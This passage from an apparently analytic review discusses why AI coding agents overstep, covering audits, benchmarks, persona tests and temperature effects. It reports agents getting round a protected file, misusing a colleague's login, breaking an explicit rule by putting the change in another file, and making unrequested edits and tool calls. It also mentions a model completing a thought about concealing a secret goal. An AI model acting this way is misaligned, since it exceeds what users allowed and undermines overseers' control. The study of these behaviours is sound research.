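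Two of the scenarios were described above. One had only "how" and "why" questions, and the other had a file locked against changes. In the third, the agent's login failed when it tried to submit finished code, and a nearby file contained a colleague's working login.

| Scenario | Sessions with the behaviour, per 100 | Model with the highest count |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 6 to 31 | Kimi K3 |
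| Protected file | 87 to 94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Colleague's login | 1 to 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |

A second judge gave every audit an overall score for overeagerness from 1 to 10. Averaged over the scenarios, Kimi K3 scored 1.53, DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.50 and GPT-5.6 Terra 1.38. About seven in ten audits scored 1. Each model's average differed by 0.47 to 0.67 points between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring scenarios, while the models differed by at most 0.43 points within any one scenario.

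The reliability formula leaves out the effect of the scenario, so the large size of that effect is not evidence against a trait. The change in which model leads from one scenario to another is more relevant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the leads are small. GPT-5.6 Terra led by at most seven sessions in 100 on the protected file, and DeepSeek V4 Pro by at most five on the colleague's login. Differences of that size could easily be chance. The leader in the protected-file scenario also depends on which judge is used, since GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average overall score of the three there, at 1.75 against 1.78 and 1.79.

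Rates so close to 0 or 100% leave little room for a trait to show. Statisticians often compare such rates by their log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of acting divided by the probability of not acting. A difference of 1 in log-odds between two models could mean rates of 50% and 73%, which are 23 points apart, or 94% and 98%, which are only about 4 points apart. In the login scenario, some agents also never came across the colleague's login, so they had no chance to misuse it.

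The only large lead is Kimi K3's on questions, the scenario where the judge's verdicts are least reliable. Based on the human check, an estimated 55% or so of the positive verdicts there were sound. If that share were the same for every model, the counts of 31, 15 and 6 would fall to about 17, 8 and 3. Kimi K3 would still come first, but its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro would be about as large as the margin of error. The share may also differ between models, since a model that often writes notes in files would make more of the disputed edits to comments and documentation. In the other two scenarios, the human checker agreed with the judge on all 18 verdicts they felt able to decide.

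The models differed more clearly when given an explicit rule against changing protected files, which only Kimi K3 kept breaking. Without the rule, all three had tried to get past the protection about equally often, perhaps because they took the protection for a fault. With the rule, the overall scores of GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell to 1.15 and 1.26, while Kimi K3's rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.89. In one of the sessions where Kimi K3 broke the rule, it called the rule a hard constraint in its reasoning, then looked for a way around it. In another, it tried to lift the protection, reread the rule, and then put the change in a different file.

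Three models that had seemed alike therefore behaved differently when one sentence changed. In the terms used above, this is an interaction, because Kimi K3 differs from the others when a rule forbids the action but hardly differs when no rule does. The result also fits how Kimi K3 handled questions. In both scenarios the conversation contained some reason to hold back, and Kimi K3 heeded it less often than the other models did. This profile is plausible, but it is based on two scenarios and nobody has yet tested it on a third.

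### Requests that leave something out

A larger experiment gives better evidence of a stable order. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built UnderSpecBench from 69 tasks in running and deploying software, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or restarting a service. They wrote each request in 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect only a contained system or a shared one. Everything else stayed fixed, including the tools and the correct outcome. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than necessary.

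The share of runs that went too far varied widely with the kind of task. Across all the agents, it was 14.4% for organising issues and project boards, 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to how the systems the agents work on are built. Closing the wrong issue affects only that issue, while a change to shared routing or alerting affects everything that depends on it. Testing an agent on only one of these kinds of task would therefore give a very misleading idea of its character.

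Three of the models ran in the same harness, OpenCode, so the harness cannot explain the differences between them. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Model in OpenCode | Runs in which it acted | Runs in which it asked | Overstepped, as a share of runs with action | Asked, as a share of runs without action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 1.7% | 56% | 10% |
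| Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 10.5% | 56% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 38.3% | 58% | 73% |

DeepSeek-v4 acted most often and Haiku least often at all four levels of clarity about the action, all four levels of precision about the target, and both levels of possible damage. We would expect such a stable order if eagerness were a trait. The ten comparisons are not independent, because they sort the same runs in different ways. They also vary the wording of the request more than the nature of the work. Still, if the order were due to chance alone, it would probably have changed in at least one comparison.

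The signs of the tendency only partly agree. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in more runs than the other two models, but only because it acted in more runs. When they acted, all three overstepped at nearly the same rate. The link between acting and not asking is stronger. Even in runs where it took no action, DeepSeek-v4 seldom asked a question, while Haiku asked one in almost three-quarters of its own no-action runs.

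Many of the requests were clear enough to carry out, so discrimination and criterion can be measured here too. As a rough approximation, requests that name a unique target count as cases for acting, and those that fit several targets equally well count as cases for asking. DeepSeek-v4 acted on 82.9% of the first and 81.3% of the second, which gives a d' of about 0.06 and a c of −0.92. Haiku's rates of 63.7% and 38.6% give a d' of 0.64 and a c of −0.03. Codex-5.1-mini falls between them on both measures. DeepSeek-v4 was much readier to act than Haiku and barely distinguished between the two kinds of request, so its eagerness is hard to separate from a failure to notice that anything was missing.

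An interaction between model and task need not count against a trait. The gap in these rates between DeepSeek-v4 and Haiku was 19 points when the request named its target and 43 points when it did not, but the models stayed in the same order. A reversal would have been a more serious problem for the trait explanation, and reversals did occur when the harness changed as well. With Haiku in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex, each model acted more often than the other at five of the ten levels. An order that depends on the harness may reflect the combination of model and harness more than the model itself.

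### Which gaps prompt a question

Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but not steadily more as the intended action grew vaguer, nor much more when a mistake could do wider damage. A model with a general reluctance to stop and ask should fail to ask about every kind of uncertainty. Haiku in Claude Code, for example, asked in 30% of runs when the request stated the action fully, 63% at the third of four levels of vagueness, and 50% at the vaguest. The researchers suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of four branches the user means, while a vague aim does not.

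*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) reports a similar preference and contrasts it with what people do. The study used recorded conversations from a building game in which one player, the architect, describes a structure and another, the builder, places the blocks. The researchers stopped each conversation at a point that might call for clarification and had a language model take over. People almost never asked about ambiguous references such as "that" or "the previous one". They guessed, placed a block, and often then asked "like that?". When they did ask for clarification, they usually asked about the task itself, such as which colour or direction the architect wanted. Models asked about references more often than people did, and about the task less often.

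In one conversation, the architect requested "the same thing on the other side". The human builder went ahead and later had to redo much of the work, while a model asked which plane to mirror the blocks across. If action bias is measured by unasked questions, the human showed more of it than the model in this case. But placing a virtual block takes little effort, and correcting a wrong guess can be quicker than clarifying the request first.

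The evidence is thin. The conversations contained only 40 ambiguous references of the kinds studied, and the researchers counted relevant questions only for the 16 that concerned objects in the game. For those 16, the best model asked five questions and the human builders asked none. The models were small or old, including Llama 2 and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also told the models, but not the human builders, to include a question whenever something seemed unclear, so the models may have asked some questions only because they were told to.

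Even so, both studies show a pattern that a single scale from cautious to eager cannot explain. A model may ask readily when it sees several things a word could mean, yet go ahead without asking when the purpose is unclear. Tests that each use only one kind of unclear request could rank the same models quite differently.

### A lean towards inaction

Moral advice contrasts even more sharply with coding. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In those where a harmful or rule-breaking act would do more good than harm, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than people did. This omission bias also appeared in a second set of dilemmas and in everyday ones adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they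 have behaved badly.

In some of the other dilemmas, a person's own interest conflicted with the good of a group. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant taking action or carrying on as before. The four models also chose it about half the time when it meant taking action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

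The models had a separate bias towards answering "no". The same dilemma can be worded as whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, or as whether to stay in the meeting and not help, so a consistent adviser who says "yes" to one wording should say "no" to the other. Between such wordings, the models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 4.6 points for people.

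An experimenter who uses only one wording can't separate a bias towards inaction from a bias towards answering "no". For example, a model might recommend acting in 20% of cases when "yes" means acting, and in 60% when "no" means acting. The first wording makes it look very passive and the second makes it look slightly active. The average is 40%, a mild lean towards inaction, and the 40-point gap measures the bias towards "no". Dong and colleagues' rewording of their questions about acting served the same purpose.

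Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgements. They argue that the conclusions of the earlier work they examined no longer stand. They were not criticising Cheung and colleagues, who varied the wording on purpose, but their result shows how easily an effect of labelling can be mistaken for a moral leaning. The "no" bias also differed between models. An earlier version of Cheung and colleagues' paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, excluded GPT-4o from its claim of a "no" bias.

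Cheung and colleagues looked for the source by comparing three versions of Meta's model Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The version that Meta had fine-tuned (trained further) as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The original version, which had learned only to continue text, did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Not all fine-tuning produces the biases, so the chatbot training is the likely cause. However, the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't identify which part of the chatbot training was responsible.

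These results rule out the simplest claim about eagerness, that training a model to be an assistant makes it favour action everywhere. Llama's chatbot training seems to have pushed its advice towards inaction. The results are weaker evidence against a trait as defined here. If every model leans towards inaction in moral dilemmas and towards action in coding, that is an effect of the situation, and the models could still rank in the same order of eagerness on both. The dilemma results come from GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, none of which were tested in Lim and Neo's audits or in UnderSpecBench. Recommending an action to someone else also differs from carrying it out. A direct test would give the same models both the dilemmas and the coding tasks, and check whether the models that edit most readily are also the least inclined to recommend doing nothing.

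### Is a narrow trait still a trait?

A defender of the trait explanation can accept all this and answer that traits are often narrow. Someone may be talkative with friends but shy with strangers, and that shyness is still a real and lasting trait. Kimi K3 might likewise tend to treat criticism as a request for repairs without being willing to borrow a colleague's login.

Psychology offers good support for this answer. According to *Personas Are Not People* (2026), a trait in Whole Trait Theory is a distribution of momentary states around a stable level, and in Trait Activation Theory, particular cues in a situation bring traits out. The paper models behaviour as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation, and noise. On this view, variation between tasks is part of the trait, as long as the response to each kind of situation is stable.

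A trait can be defined narrowly enough to fit any result. If Kimi K3 leads in one scenario and someone then credits it with a trait for that scenario, the trait only restates the result. Anyone proposing a narrow trait has to specify in advance which feature of the situation brings it out, then predict behaviour in new situations that share that feature. The reliability formula also applies, with the new situations drawn from the narrower class. For Kimi K3, these might be thirty kinds of critical question about documents, spreadsheets and travel bookings as well as code. Each would need a matching version in which the user plainly asks for the change, to show that the model can tell a question from a request.

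Narrowing the trait also weakens the case for it over the other explanations. It would be difficult for a template or a set of tools to explain why a model acted too readily in advice, coding and conversation, under many layouts, but a model that does so only after questions in a coding session could be responding to the layout of coding sessions. All of Lim and Neo's audits used the same short system message, which cast the model as Claude Code and listed coding tools. The message also told the model to make the smallest change that would accomplish the user's request, which presupposes that there is a change to make.

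## Changing the character: persona prompts and system messages

The system message in Lim and Neo's audits gave the model both a character and an instruction about how much to edit. An experimenter who rewrites such a message to test the persona explanation can easily change both at once. If the agent then makes fewer edits, either change could be the reason.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call their version of the persona explanation the persona selection model. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from books, websites and other documents. They claim that this teaches it to simulate the people and characters in those documents, because predicting what someone will write next requires information about them. They also claim that post-training, which turns the pre-trained model into a product, mostly refines the model's picture of one character,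 the Assistant. If so, anyone who wants to predict what an AI assistant will do should ask what sort of character the Assistant is.

Part of the evidence comes from training and from models' internal activity. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start to say it wants to harm people, as if it had learned that the Assistant is malicious. The rest comes from ordinary behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blazer. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about concealing a secret goal, it completed the thought with the goal of making paperclips, which is common among AIs in stories about AI takeover. It is hard to see why a developer would train a model to say any of this, but the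 characters in its training data do talk this way.

The persona explanation fits some behaviour less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Models also make mistakes such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, and some meaningless strings of characters can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suspect that in such cases the model is still simulating the Assistant but doing it badly.

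That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any behaviour that suits no character can be explained as bad writing. An agent that reports that a bug is gone and then edits the code anyway seems similar to the example of Haiku and the sum. A supporter of the persona explanation could call this agent a character who cannot bear to be idle, or a poor rendering of a sensible one. Supporters therefore need to state in advance which characters will edit more.

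Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains. They describe two extremes. In the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. In the operating system view, the network only runs a simulation, and every goal belongs to a character in it. Between these, post-training might create a simple "router" that switches between characters to serve a goal none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. By the same reasoning, training that rewards finished tasks could favour whichever character would keep working, even if no character was especially eager.

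They give two reasons to think the Assistant explains most of an assistant's behaviour. Post-training may teach a model little that is new, and reusing a character it already knows is an easy way to fit the training. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training. The post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* goes further and calls persona theory an incomplete account of current and future AI behaviour.

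### Preferences outside the Assistant's turn

One of their tests checks whether the Assistant's preferences affect what the model writes in the user's turn. In the prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request. Heads means a harmless probability problem, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it generally favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the pre-trained model it was built from typically gave each side about 50%.

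The model was predicting the user's words, so a preference limited to the Assistant's lines should not have affected them. Marks and colleagues see several possible explanations. The network itself may have acquired the preference, it may predict that stories will go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters.

In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on open models with 400 prompts, varying which task came first and which side of the coin each was assigned so that a general bias towards "heads" would cancel out. Pre-trained models again showed little or no preference. Among the post-trained models, the average probability of the harmless outcome was about 83% for Qwen 2.5 14B but 54% for Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly towards the harmful outcome. In all six models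 checked, task pairs on which the Assistant had a stronger preference also tended to produce a stronger lean in the user's turn. Nguyen concludes that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines, but cannot tell whether the Assistant character leaks into the user's turn or post-training has biased the underlying predictor.

The test could easily be adapted to action bias by having the coin decide whether the user asks an agent to edit some files or to leave them alone. If a post-trained model favoured the edit and its pre-trained version did not, the tendency would extend beyond the Assistant's turn.

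An experimenter could also have the model predict what another character will do, for example in a story where an engineer named Dana receives a stale bug report. If a careful Dana edits less often than a hasty one, and the Assistant edits about as often as the hasty one, that supports the persona explanation. If every version of Dana edits as often as the Assistant does, the cause is probably something common to all the characters. The experimenter should run the same test on the pre-trained model, because engineers in ordinary documents usually fix the bugs reported to them. Nguyen suggested a version of the coin test about third parties but did not run it.

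### A character is also an instruction

"You are cautious" describes a character, but a model can also follow it as an instruction to hold back. Gloaguen and colleagues reduced unnecessary edits with a prompt that permitted inaction and described no character, so instruction-following is a serious alternative to the persona explanation.

*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) distinguishes prompts that state the expected behaviour, such as a request to answer concisely in pirate speech, from prompts that give a profile and leave the model to infer what such a person would do. A test for a persona effect on action bias needs the second kind, and the profile should not mention acting, asking, checking or caution. One system message might say that the assistant spent thirty years restoring manuscripts for a national library, and another that it spent ten years launching start-ups. Before the experiment,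 independent judges should decide which character in each pair would change a file more readily, and the experimenter should keep only the pairs on which they agree. There should be several characters of each kind, so that the result does not depend on the peculiarities of one profile.

The instructions must also stay the same. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) added identical constraints, which did not mention the role, to prompts with and without a persona. The persona made models follow some of these constraints less strictly. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) also reports that models with an assigned persona followed precise instructions less accurately than models without one in most rounds of a conversation. A model playing a manuscript restorer might therefore edit less only because it is following the request less closely. To rule this out, the test needs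 cases in which an edit is required. A hesitant character should raise the criterion, c, without much change in discrimination, d'.

The table compares an agent that only obeys instructions about acting with one whose behaviour also depends on its character.

| System message | Obedience only | Persona effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of the same length | No change | No change |
| Instruction to hold back, no character | Fewer edits | Fewer edits |
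| Hesitant character, no mention of acting | No change | Fewer edits |
| Details mixed from many characters' lives | No change | Little change |
| Hesitant character, with an instruction to go ahead | Same rate as with the instruction alone | Fewer edits than with the instruction alone |

The last row is adapted from *More Than Just Style* (2026), which trained personality preferences into models and then gave the models prompts that agreed or conflicted with the training. The paper points out that a tendency can become much weaker without reversing, so the size of a change matters as well as its direction.

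Even with a well-written profile, playing a part on request is a form of obedience, so a model told to be a manuscript restorer may be better described as the Assistant imitating one. The ideal prompt would evoke a character without asking the model to play one.

### Biographies and their controls

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used prompts of this kind to study 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. In one condition, the prompt contained up to 32 questions about the person's life with first-person answers, but not the person's name or any request to play a role.

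The researchers could also vary the strength of the character by changing the number of facts. After four facts, 0.3% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers identified it as the person. The share rose to 25% after ten facts and 50% after 32. It reached 80 to 100% for famous people and stayed at zero for some obscure ones, while a system message that openly assigned the role produced 100%. In an experiment on action bias, the edit rate should follow the same curve if the character is responsible. It should barely change after four facts, when the model has read extra text but has not yet taken on the character.

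Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model in character internally treats the character's false beliefs as true. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. For each persona, they compared false statements the person would have believed, such as the belief of Darwin's contemporaries that an ether carries light, with false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. The biographies lowered the probe's scores for both kinds, but less for the beliefs the person would have held, a difference the researchers call the protection gap.

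They then replaced the biographies with other text in the same question-and-answer format. On Llama, neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica produced a gap of 0.33, biographical facts drawn at random from the other 14 personas produced 0.67, and the correct biography produced 0.88. Neutral text accounted for over a third of the effect and mixed biographies for about three-quarters, so only the remaining 0.21 can be attributed to the particular person described. The claim in the paper's main text that the controls do not reproduce the effect is too strong for Llama. It is more accurate for the smaller Qwen 3 8B, where the correct biography gave a gap of 1.18, mixed biographies gave −0.27, and two kinds of neutral text gave −0.16 and −2.24.

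An experimenter who tested Llama with only Darwin's biography and a blank prompt would have attributed the whole 0.88 to Darwin. The same mistake could happen when testing how a manuscript restorer persona affects an edit rate. Qwen's results are a further reason for caution, because neutral text had a large effect and two versions of it gave very different results.

The study also suggests that a model can play a character without adopting many of the character's beliefs. Further training on in-character answers made Llama identify itself as the right person 98% of the time. But when the researchers presented one of the person's false beliefs as something Llama had said and then challenged it, Llama defended the belief only 14% of the time. It often withdrew the claim while still speaking in character. An agent might likewise talk like a hesitant restorer but still edit as freely as before.

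### Removing the character at the moment of choice

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined actions, though in fiction. It stopped 40 stories partway through, half of them English short stories and half Chinese drama scripts, and had a language model play the main characters from that point. Each character had a card describing its traits, relationships and goals. Each of six models played all 40 stories.

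Whenever a character made a choice with consequences, the researchers ran the model again without the card, leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge model rated how hard each action pushed on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross. "Cross" meant crossing a line by means such as force, theft or deception. The judge also read the card and the situation without seeing the action and decided which step the card called for, sometimes also accepting a neighbouring step.

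There were 3,846 such decisions, of which 2,824 involved characters who stayed recognisable when interviewed during the story. With the card in place, 80 to 86% of actions fitted it, depending on the model, but 72 to 81% fitted it even without the card. The action both fitted the card and differed in strength from the model's default in only 7 to 18% of decisions.

| Step the card called for | Share of decisions | Action matched, with card | Action matched, without card |
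|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 59% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 66% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 80% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 70% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 80% | 66% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who a character is, while the model limits how far the character will go. The default was weaker than the card called for in about one decision in six and stronger in about one in ten. The stories also became subdued. The author resolves the central tension in 39 of the 40 originals, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. Most often the characters kept their goals but waited and avoided anything irreversible.

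The scale itself may explain part of this apparent ceiling. "Cross" and "yield" are its two ends, so any pull towards the middle will look like caution when the target is "cross" and boldness when it is "yield". Characters did also err towards boldness, missing "yield" a third of the time, more often than they missed "cross".

The "hold" row is the closest to action bias, since holding is roughly what an agent should do with code that already works. A card that called for holding raised the rate of holding by only three points, and with about 190 decisions in that row, the rise could be chance. In about 28% of those decisions, the character pushed harder than "hold". This may not be overeagerness, because the judge sometimes accepted the neighbouring step and a story, unlike a stale bug report, has no correct answer.

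The design may also understate what the persona contributes. When the researchers removed the card, they kept the story so far, including everything the character had done while the card was in place, and a model can infer a good deal about the character from that. In separate replays where GPT-5.5 never had the cards, it did at first infer the characters from their world and earlier scenes. The five steps are also coarse, so a persona that changed the manner of an action but not its force would appear to have no effect.

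The default also involves a persona. Zhang and colleagues describe it as what the post-trained assistant does in the character's circumstances, so the caution they attribute to the model may belong to the Assistant persona. The character cards also contain goals and statements of how the character behaves under certain conditions, which are close to instructions. *ANIMASK* measures how much a whole card changes behavior but does not separate the effect of the character from that of the instructions.

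### Describing a character and acting like one

*Stable Personas* seems to point the other way, since the assigned character accounted for about 92% of the variance in the models' self-ratings, and the choice of model for almost none. Seven models received descriptions of a person with high, moderate or low levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each then wrote about a working day in the first person and filled in a questionnaire about its symptoms. On a scale from 0 to 36, the average scores were 29.0 for the high level, 18.5 for moderate and 1.2 for low. Three of the seven models also rated the written accounts without seeing the descriptions, and the character explained 89.5% of the variance in those ratings.

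A model that was only following instructions would produce much the same result. The descriptions came from the diagnostic criteria for ADHD, with words or numbers showing how strong each symptom was, and the questionnaire measures those same symptoms. A model could score well by repeating what it had just read. Impulsiveness is a symptom of ADHD, so the study is related to action bias, but the models only described a working day and never had to decide whether to act.

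Models' self-ratings also matched their writing poorly. With no character assigned, models rated themselves 14.7 on average, while the three raters gave the written accounts an average of 2.2. In 18-turn conversations, the self-ratings of the high-ADHD characters hardly changed, but the raters' scores for their writing fell by 3.5 points between the sixth turn and the last. A coding session can run much longer than 18 turns, so a hesitant character might fade before the agent reaches the decision that matters.

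*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found a similar split between description and behaviour. Persona prompts shifted models' self-reported traits in the intended direction, but the models' behaviour on other tasks mostly did not reveal whether they had received a persona. In *ANIMASK*, too, how well a character expressed its traits in interviews was almost unrelated to how often its card changed its actions, with correlations from −0.22 to 0.09.

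Experimenters should therefore test for the character by looking for other behaviour that the profile implies but does not mention. The model's answer when asked whether it feels hesitant does not prove that the character is present. The manuscript restorer might choose older words, take more interest in where a document came from, and give longer answers about paper than about marketing. If these features and the edit rate rise and fall together across a dozen characters, the character probably influences the editing. If the edit rate falls but the other features stay the same, the model is more likely treating something in the profile as an instruction.

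### What a change in behaviour would mean

None of these studies measured action bias, and their results seem to conflict on how much a character matters, partly because they measured different things. A character strongly affects what a model says about itself, but has much less effect on how forcefully it acts in a story where its default behavior would usually have suited the character anyway.

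Characters can change choices more thoroughly than that. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks. When Gemma-3-27B played an evil persona, its preferences correlated at −0.15 with those it had as the Assistant. The researchers also found no clear sign in the model's internal activity of a preference that all the personas shared. This is some evidence against a fixed set of preferences underlying every character, though the personas came from prompts, so the model could again have been complying with instructions. Gilg and colleagues respond that they could make the model choose against its persona prompt by changing its internal activity.

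If a hesitant character reduces unneeded edits and neutral text of the same length does not, that would show that a character can affect action bias, but not that the Assistant's usual eagerness comes from its character. Similarly, an actor who naturally walks quickly can play a slow old man, but this doesn't mean his quick walk was a performance. The case would be stronger if the edit rates of many characters followed the order that human judges predicted, with the Assistant's rate falling among those of the helpful, forward characters it most resembles.

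An edit rate that stays flat across personas is just as ambiguous. Post-training may have fixed the Assistant so firmly that a paragraph in the system message changes little besides its vocabulary. In that case the persona explanation would still be right, because the experiment would have failed to change the persona. A null result is therefore informative only if the model actually took on the new character.

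It would cast doubt on the persona explanation if the model's rate of unneeded edits stayed almost the same across characters that people expect to differ in eagerness. The model would have to show that it had taken on each character, both in its tone and in choices where the Assistant is normally consistent. A plain instruction to hold back would also have to lower the rate, to show that it can change. The samples would have to be large, because detecting a fall from 31% to 21% 80% of the time takes about 300 sessions per character, three times as many as Lim and Neo ran for each model in each scenario.

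A defender could reply that the Assistant takes over from the restorer at the moment of editing. If so, the restorer's manner should give way to the Assistant's just before the tool call in sessions with unneeded edits, but not in sessions without them.

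## Changing temperature, sampling and the chance of stopping

Unlike persona tests, which change the text the model reads, sampling tests keep the text the same and change how software draws tokens from the model's probabilities. If an agent in such a test edits working code at one temperature but leaves it alone at another, at least part of its eagerness is a decoding artifact.

### What temperature does to a choice

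Dividing the logits by the temperature, T, produces a distribution that *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) calls Boltzmann-like, after the physics formula for how particles spread over energy levels at a given temperature.

Suppose the model has one way to act and one way to stop, and let D be the logit for acting minus the logit for stopping. The probability of acting is then

p(act) = sigmoid(D/T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/T))

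When the model is more likely to stop than to act, D is negative, and dividing it by a temperature leaves it negative. So the probability of acting rises towards 50% as the temperature goes up and falls towards zero as it goes down, but it stays below 50%.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) varies the temperature of a small classifier that predicts whether a question needs a tool, rather than of the language model itself. With the cutoff for calling a tool at 50%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 left the number of calls unchanged for two models, at 2,128 and 1,309. With the cutoff at 90%, the same change reduced the smaller model's calls from 1,178 to 293.

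An agent usually has several ways to begin an action. It might write "I'll fix that", "Let me update the file", or go straight to a tool call. With more than two options, each option's probability at temperature T depends on its probability at T = 1:

p(option, T) = p(option)^(1/T) / sum of p^(1/T) over all options

If stopping has a probability of 0.4 and three openings of the same action have 0.2 each, greedy decoding always stops, because stopping is the most likely single token. The agent acts 43% of the time at T = 0.5 and 60% of the time at T = 1. This is a clear decoding artifact, because changing the temperature raises the rate of acting past 50% and makes a restrained agent look eager, while the model's probabilities stay the same.

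The opposite can happen too. The agent may have one standard way to begin an edit and several ways to hold back, such as ending its turn, asking a question or offering to make the change.

| Options, with their probabilities at T = 1 | Acts, greedy | Acts, T = 0.5 | Acts, T = 1 | Acts, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One way to act (0.3), one way to stop (0.7) | 0% | 16% | 30% | 40% |
| Three ways to act (0.2 each), one way to stop (0.4) | 0% | 43% | 60% | 68% |
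| One way to act (0.4), three ways to hold back (0.2 each) | 100% | 57% | 40% | 32% |

In the last row, greedy decoding creates the action bias. Researchers often set the temperature to zero to make results easier to repeat, but this can hide or produce eagerness. The natural baseline is sampling at T = 1 with no other restrictions, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

These formulas describe a single choice, with the earlier text held fixed. A model that reasons before it acts will also write different reasoning at a different temperature, and that reasoning may change D. Temperature can therefore affect a full session in ways the formulas do not predict.

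### Small chances over a long session

A modest chance of acting at each turn becomes a large one over a session. If an agent that has not yet taken an unrequested action has a 30% chance of taking one at each of five turns, the chance that it takes at least one is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. At T = 0.5, the chance per turn falls to about 16% and the chance over the session to about 57%, and under greedy decoding both are zero.

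So the rate for a whole session can cross 50% even when the agent has only two options at each turn, as it does in this example at a temperature of about 0.44. Most measurements of action bias count sessions, so two measurements could differ only because the temperature or the number of turns differed.

Rare actions show the effect even more strongly. An agent with a 1% chance of running a destructive command at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of running at least one. Halving the temperature reduces that to about 1%, because it squares the odds at every step. If an agent's worst actions almost vanish when the temperature falls slightly, they probably come from occasionally sampling unlikely tokens.

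### Sweeping temperature and top-p

The obvious experiment is to run the same cases many times at each of several temperatures. It should also vary the rules that discard unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, while top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens.

These rules can remove the option to stop. Suppose an agent reaches twenty points where it has a 5% chance of ending its turn and a 95% chance of continuing with one particular token. Under plain sampling, it has a 64% chance of ending its turn at one of them. With p set to 0.9, the leading token alone exceeds the threshold, so the software discards the end-of-turn token each time and the agent cannot stop at any of them. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) notes that under top-k, a run ends only if the end token is among the k most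 likely tokens and the software then samples it.

The sweep should include cases where the agent ought to act. If it stops making needless edits at T = 0.5 or without top-p but still makes the needed ones, the sampling settings were largely responsible for the needless edits. If it stops making both kinds, the new settings have only made it less active.

In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether temperature affects one form of overeagerness, calling tools that a request does not strictly require. For example, an agent asked for a bank balance might also fetch the user's transaction history. They gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools available for each. The models averaged about 0.7 needless calls per request. The researchers had predicted that temperature would matter little if each model applied a fixed threshold for how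 relevant a tool had to be, and they report that it had little effect. The wording of the request mattered much more. Precise requests produced almost no needless calls, while vague ones led the models to call 2.7 times as many tools as necessary.

This is the best direct evidence that action bias does not come mainly from random sampling. It does not favour a trait over a persona, since either could set the threshold, and it does not rule out an effect of layout. The benchmark was also strict, counting only what the user's literal words required, though human annotators judged most of the extra calls unwanted or neutral.

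A flat average can also hide changes in individual cases. Suppose an agent has two options in every case, and at T = 1 it acts 30% of the time in half of the cases and 70% of the time in the other half. Its average is 50% at every temperature, but under greedy decoding it never acts in the first half and always acts in the second. Temperature has no effect on an even choice and little on a near-certain one, so an experimenter should report the change for each case, grouped by how likely the action was at T = 1.

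### Temperature studies of preferences and personality

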